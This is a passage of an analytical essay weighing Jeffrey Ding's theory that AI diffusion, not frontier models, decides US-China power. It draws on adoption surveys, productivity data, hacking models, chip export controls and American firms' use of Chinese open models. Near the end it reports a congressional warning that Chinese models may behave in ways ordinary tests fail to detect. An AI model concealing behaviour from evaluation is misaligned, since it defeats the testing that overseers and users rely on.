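Chambers reports in *China leads generative AI adoption while USA tops implementation* that a SAS survey of 1,600 decision-makers found China ahead in adopting generative AI. American organisations were slightly ahead in fully implementing it.

Greater China and North America appear to have been level in regular use of AI for work, according to McKinsey's figures. In Greater China, 25 per cent of respondents used it only for work and another 31 per cent used it both for work and privately, for a total of 56 per cent. In North America, the shares were 15 and 42 per cent, for a total of 57 per cent. Both totals match the overall figures. CSIS also sees a Chinese lead in this data, but it bases that on the shares who used AI only for work.

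China's official count of generative AI users is much higher than Microsoft's estimate. The China Internet Network Information Center, the state body that tracks internet use, reported 515 million users in June 2025, or 36.5 per cent of the population. Microsoft's rate implies about 150 million. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for devices and markets it does not cover. Its estimate relies more on that adjustment in China, where many people use Chinese apps on their phones, so it may miss some users. An official survey can overstate use, because it can count someone who has tried a chatbot a few times as a user. Even by Microsoft's estimate, China has 2.6 times as many users as the United States, though the rate matters more than the total for Ding's theory.

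Cheap models are another argument for a Chinese lead. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models, which firms can download and adapt, make it cheap to deploy AI across factories and logistics networks. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* adds that open models give firms more privacy and control over their data. A factory that runs such a model on its own server can adopt AI without the cloud, which makes cloud adoption a less reliable sign of AI use. But the poor sales of DeepSeek machines suggest that running models locally is difficult too.

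China's government has also made diffusion an explicit goal. Its 2017 AI plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" policy, first outlined in the government's 2024 work report, aims instead to embed AI in every sector. As Kong and Li explain in *From "Digital Foundations" to "AI Everywhere"* (2026), the recommendations for the next five-year plan formalise the policy and treat AI as a general-purpose technology. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set a target of over 70 per cent penetration for AI agents and new intelligent devices by 2027. Such targets may speed up adoption, but they give officials a reason to buy systems for show, as some apparently did with DeepSeek.

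The case against a Chinese lead relies on Microsoft's figures, slow cloud adoption and weak evidence about smaller firms. Deloitte and HKU's *AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) surveyed more than 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong and found uneven results from AI, though most planned to increase their budgets. But 44 per cent of the executives worked at firms with more than 5,000 employees, and Ding's argument is mostly about the small and medium-sized businesses that such surveys tend to miss. He cites a 2020 report that fewer than one in ten of these businesses in China had started projects using data-based predictions to improve their operations.

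### What counts as adoption

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Seow asks what counts as successful uptake of a technology. The figures disagree largely because they measure different levels of uptake, from a purchase or occasional use to regular use and full implementation.

Measured AI adoption can depend more on which firms are surveyed and what they are asked than on the country. NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* reports that 69 per cent of firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia had adopted AI, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives between November 2025 and January 2026. The US Census Bureau, whose sample represents the whole range of American businesses, most of them small, found only 17 to 20 per cent using it between December 2025 and May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger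 firms*. That difference is more than twice the widest gap between China and the United States in the three comparisons above.

Ding's history suggests that uptake matters most when firms reorganise their work around a technology. The Connecticut mill with its single large motor would have counted as an adopter of electricity, but the large gains came only when factories reorganised. For a comparison that fits his theory, researchers would need to ask small and large firms in both countries the same questions about which tasks they had changed, and none of the figures above comes from such a survey.

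Comparing productivity would avoid the problem of defining uptake, but it is too early for that to show whether China is slower to put AI to use. The executives in the NBER survey reported only small effects from AI so far. Ding notes that China's total factor productivity growth fell from 2.8 per cent a year in the decade before the global financial crisis to 0.7 per cent in 2009–2018. Growth slowed in many other economies too, and the period ended before generative AI appeared.

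### Ding's position now

Ding still holds that China has a diffusion deficit. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), the 360th issue of ChinAI, he responds to *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic. *2028* argues that the United States has only a limited time to secure its lead. Ding says Anthropic assumes that China would win on adoption if its models came close to America's. He says his research "thoroughly debunks" this assumption, and gives cloud computing as his example.

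That claim is stronger than his evidence supports. Slow cloud adoption is a good reason to doubt that Chinese firms will automatically use AI more than American ones, but it does not show how much they use AI now. Present figures do not prove that China leads in AI use across the economy or that the United States has a large lead.

Ding has had to concede more about the quality of Chinese models. In "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", a June 2023 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding wrote that in large language models "China trails years, not months, behind its international competitors". They blamed censorship, a shortage of good Chinese-language training data and a reliance on Western labs for new approaches. By November 2024 Ding had acknowledged that some Chinese models were beating their strongest Western rivals on certain benchmarks. The research group Epoch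 AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the most advanced American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and the best Chinese models are still some months behind.

The 2023 statement was about innovation capacity, so the smaller gap between US and Chinese models does not refute Ding's claim about diffusion. China's diffusion deficit could even grow if Chinese labs catch up while small firms adopt AI no faster than before. But China could have a larger deficit than the United States and still use AI more widely, if it were far enough ahead in innovation.

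## Whether AI will follow the pattern, and what policy would follow

Ding's forecast that the United States will gain more from AI than China rests on four premises: that AI is a general-purpose technology; that its main gains will come late, through wide use; that no country can turn a lead in the most advanced models into lasting dominance before those gains arrive; and that the breadth of a country's engineering workforce will decide how much it gains. If the third premise is false, a country with excellent technical colleges could still lose to one with more advanced models.

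### Recognising the technology in advance

In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Drezner calls the theory "purely retrospective in its utility". He argues that if green technologies spread more widely than AI, diffusing them would probably require different institutions from those AI needs. A government that had trained AI engineers would then have trained the wrong people. In his book, Ding acknowledges "the speculative nature of technological forecasting".

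Ding's reply relies on Petralia's patent measure. AI would look like a general-purpose technology if its patents were spread across fields such as medicine, farm machinery and banking rather than clustered in computing. Patents can be counted long before a technology affects productivity. But they show where inventors hope to use a technology, not whether it proves worthwhile, and applicants may add a fashionable term to an ordinary invention. He claims only that such methods can help with forecasting before a technology's full impact appears.

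Drezner's objection is now much weaker for AI. In the four-country NBER survey, 69 per cent of firms used AI but only 41 per cent used it to generate text, the most common application, so at least 28 per cent used it only for other things. Even people who disagree about how fast AI will change the world expect it to reach most of the economy. It is harder to say whether AI will spread as electricity did, because AI can do some of the research and engineering itself.

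### Fast uptake, small gains

American firms had the highest adoption rate in the survey, at 78 per cent. Yet across the four countries, 89 per cent of executives reported no effect on labour productivity over the previous three years, and the average gain was 0.29 per cent, according to NBER. Executives used AI for about an hour and a half a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or roughly half a percentage point a year. American executives expected 2.3 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent among American employees.

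Ding's theory predicts small early gains, but early gains would also be small if AI were never going to raise productivity much. The survey closed in January 2026, so it covers firms' experience with older, weaker models.

The wait could be shorter than it was for electricity. Factory owners had to replace engines and rearrange buildings they had already paid for. A firm can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, though reorganising work around it takes longer. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine the pace. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They see this as a reason to ask how trials could become faster, not as proof that AI will change little.

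Narayanan and Kapoor argued earlier, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in their sense. Webster counted them among the sceptics, who think human-level AI is decades away if it comes at all, in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (2025). Narayanan and Kapoor now expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but still expect its effects to be slow. A person can therefore accept Ding's second premise without doubting that AI will improve quickly.

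### Could a short lead become permanent?

Many people in Washington see the AI contest as a sprint to build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI at least as capable as people at almost all intellectual work. According to Asia Society, the dominant belief in Washington is that whoever builds it first will gain a lasting, possibly permanent, advantage.

In *2028*, Anthropic argues that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. As AI models do more of the research that produces their successors, the advantage in computing power grows into "a durable lead in AI itself". Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. But it also says that the competition has no finish line, and that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and more effectively. That position is closer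 to Ding's view than his criticism of the paper suggests.

AI that improves itself could widen a leader's advantage in capability without lengthening its lead in time. In a hypothetical example, two laboratories follow the same path, one 12 months behind the other. The first doubling of capability takes each laboratory 12 months, the second 6 and the third 3. When the leader completes its first doubling, it is twice as capable as the follower. Nine months later, the leader has reached 8 times its starting level and the follower about 1.7 times, so the leader is nearly five times as capable but still 12 months ahead. To keep the follower from ever catching up, the leader must move along the path faster, perhaps with more chips, or use those 12 months to obstruct its rival.

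Recent evidence suggests that AI cannot yet do all of this research. Kapoor and colleagues find that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, but see a growing gap between its performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they tested AI agents on open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Researchers must choose a worthwhile question and judge what the results mean, and neither is easy to check automatically. If people still have to do that work, they will limit how fast the cycle can run.

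Ding makes a similar argument about organisations. OpenAI had a team of three engineers build a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time, the team spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and the engineers' main job became monitoring the AI agents and designing the environment they worked in. Ding asks how long such adjustments would take across a whole economy or army.

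An AI laboratory can automate its own research without waiting for the rest of the economy to adopt the technology. Only its own staff have to reorganise their work, and they already know the technology better than almost anyone. The long delays in Ding's history are therefore good evidence of how slowly AI will spread through farms and hospitals, but much weaker evidence of how slowly it will change AI research.

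Ding also mocks forecasters for always putting transformative AI two years away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in January 2025 that it would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and the company now expects it by 2028. The slipping date is a reason to distrust precise forecasts, but AI's rapid progress on tasks that are easy to verify makes the possibility of transformative AI harder to dismiss. One reader of Ding's newsletter praised his book but commented that Ding had not taken rapid AI self-improvement seriously enough.

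### Hacking and military power

Hacking is the clearest case where having a technology first matters even before it is widely used. In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners. According to Anthropic, the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. The company argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure.

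Ding sees some validity in this, because Chinese rules may require laboratories to report vulnerabilities to the government, though it is unclear whom they cover. He is not convinced that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Such a lead can also be brief. Anthropic puts the current American lead over the best Chinese models at several months or more, and notes that Chinese labs often release models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. A few attackers with a capable model don't need their whole country to adopt AI, but defenders depend on diffusion because a fix protects only the hospitals and power companies that install it.

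Anthropic also expects armies to deploy new AI capabilities "in weeks, not years". *Engines of Power* (2023), by Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues instead that the military effects of general-purpose technologies are broad and delayed, and favour countries with a strong industrial base in the technology. Its main case is electricity, which transformed armed forces over decades, largely through communications, transport and logistics. The electricity case is a reasonable guide to most military work, but less so to hacking, which needs few operators and runs on computers that armies already have.

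It is also unclear which country's armed forces would adopt AI faster. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre say that China's policy of joining civilian and military development gives it a structural advantage, and that American procurement is slow. But Ding reports in a forthcoming paper that China lags well behind the United States in sharing technology, facilities and people between the civilian and military sectors.

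Ding designed his theory to explain economic growth more than military power. When ChinaTalk asked him why long-term productivity growth was all that mattered for great powers, he first said that technology affects a range of things. He told the South China Morning Post's *China vs. USA* (2026) that long-run growth is central to a country's military influence. But a confrontation can end before long-run growth affects the outcome. If a year's lead in AI let one country disable another's defences, the third premise would be false even if Ding were right about productivity.

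### Who adapts AI when AI can write software?

The fourth premise depends on people having to do the work of adaptation, but AI agents can now write much of the software this requires. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, Wei and Solingen therefore ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers and could drive its own diffusion.

If AI could do engineers' work, a country short of engineers could rent that work by the hour from a data centre. Training engineers widely would matter less, and money, electricity and chips would matter more. OpenAI's experiment is partial evidence of this shift, because three people produced software that would once have needed a larger team.

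But those three people were skilled engineers, and they still had to set the agents' goals and catch their mistakes. A clinic or a printing firm would also need someone who understands its work well enough to notice when an agent has built the wrong thing. Demand may shift from people who write code to people who know a trade and can supervise software. Ding could accommodate this shift, since he already argues that skill infrastructure changes form from one revolution to the next, but he would then have to say which skills count before seeing which country succeeds.

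More than 90 per cent of the executives in the NBER survey said AI had not affected employment so far. The executives expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 per cent over the next three years, mostly through less hiring. These figures cover all occupations, so they do not show whether firms will need fewer engineers.

### Training for a marathon

In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), Ding argues that the United States is preparing for a sprint to artificial general intelligence when it should have a national strategy for a "diffusion marathon", the decades-long spread of AI through its economy. He told the South China Morning Post that what matters is which country can get breakthroughs to small and medium-sized businesses in places like Qinghai, an inland Chinese province, or Iowa, where he grew up.

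Ding recommends training AI engineers at more institutions, supporting partnerships between government and companies, and helping smaller firms develop their AI capabilities, according to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (2025). He would rather see the United States "running fast" than restricting China's access to technology. He also thinks turning away Chinese students is self-destructive, because they add to America's supply of AI engineers.

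In its AI plan, the Trump administration recognises slow adoption as a bottleneck. Ding compares the plan to treating a sprained ankle while the patient bleeds to death, because he thinks the administration has done far more harm than good to American diffusion overall.

Drezner doubts that politicians will follow such advice, because if power transitions begin decades before anyone can see them, the benefits will arrive long after today's leaders have left office. In a reply that Drezner and colleagues also print, Ding cites the training programmes in the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act as long-term investments, provided the government fully implements them. He adds that scholars can at least tell leaders what not to do. He says his job was to explain how technology changes the balance of power, and he leaves policy decisions to policymakers.

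Politicians may support diffusion when someone also gains from it straight away. Congress funded training through the CHIPS Act, whose best-known purpose was to bring semiconductor factories to the United States and which also offered quick benefits to a favoured industry. Similarly, the land-grant college law of 1862 gave states federal land to sell or use at once, decades before most of the colleges' engineers graduated.

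### Whether to restrict chips

Ding's doubts about restricting China are harder to defend for chips, because using AI widely takes computing power, as training it does. Each answer from a model uses some, and an agent working for hours uses much more. Anthropic therefore argues that China needs advanced chips to serve users as well as to train models. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites another study's estimate that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

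Someone who accepts Ding's theory could support export controls because Chinese firms can't spread AI through their economy if they can't run enough of it. The argument is stronger if AI agents take over engineers' work, since some of the skill that used to come from colleges would then depend on chips.

Ding objects that export controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and lead suppliers to reorganise in ways that future controls cannot reach. These drawbacks hardly matter if AI transforms the world by 2028, but they become serious if its main effects take more than ten years, because China could have enough chips of its own by then.

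Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls restrict, answers that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls began and still trails far behind. The figures support Anthropic's argument for the next few years but are a poor guide to the late 2030s. Huawei's share could also fall without its output falling, since its share would halve if Nvidia doubled its output and Huawei's stayed the same.

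Webster recommends preparing for a marathon because the government could still speed up if a sprint began. This argument works for training and electricity supply but less well for chips, because the United States cannot easily recover chips it has sold to China, and it cannot undo a Chinese chip industry that its controls helped to create.

Much of Ding's programme does not depend on settling this dispute. Kahl and Mitre want strict export controls, but they also want tax credits and grants to bring AI into factories, and large investments in retraining.

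### Chinese models in American firms

Wei and Solingen ask whether dependence on foreign technology could create bottlenecks for a country trying to spread it. American companies' use of Chinese open models provides a test. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China jointly reported that these models were already widely used across the American economy. Firms chose them because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best. The committees compared them to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which small American telephone carriers kept buying despite official warnings. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House*, the committees warned that removing entrenched models could take years and cost taxpayers billions.

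The details suggest a weaker dependence on Chinese AI than the comparison implies. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), and uses them for about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimates that replacing one of them, which is embedded in a larger system, could take six months. Neither company has paid the models' developers.

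So far this looks more like Ding's account than Gilpin's. American firms are using foreign inventions to improve their own services, and the inventors collect no monopoly profit from these two customers. A company can also keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer withdraws it.

Anthropic says Chinese laboratories are starting to keep their best models to themselves, which would leave American users with ageing ones. The committees also warn that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests fail to detect. They want the United States to develop its own open models, and *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) argues for the same. A competitive American model would let firms like Airbnb and DoorDash depend less on China without giving up cheap AI. If Washington barred Chinese models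 before such an alternative existed, it would slow the spread of AI in the United States.
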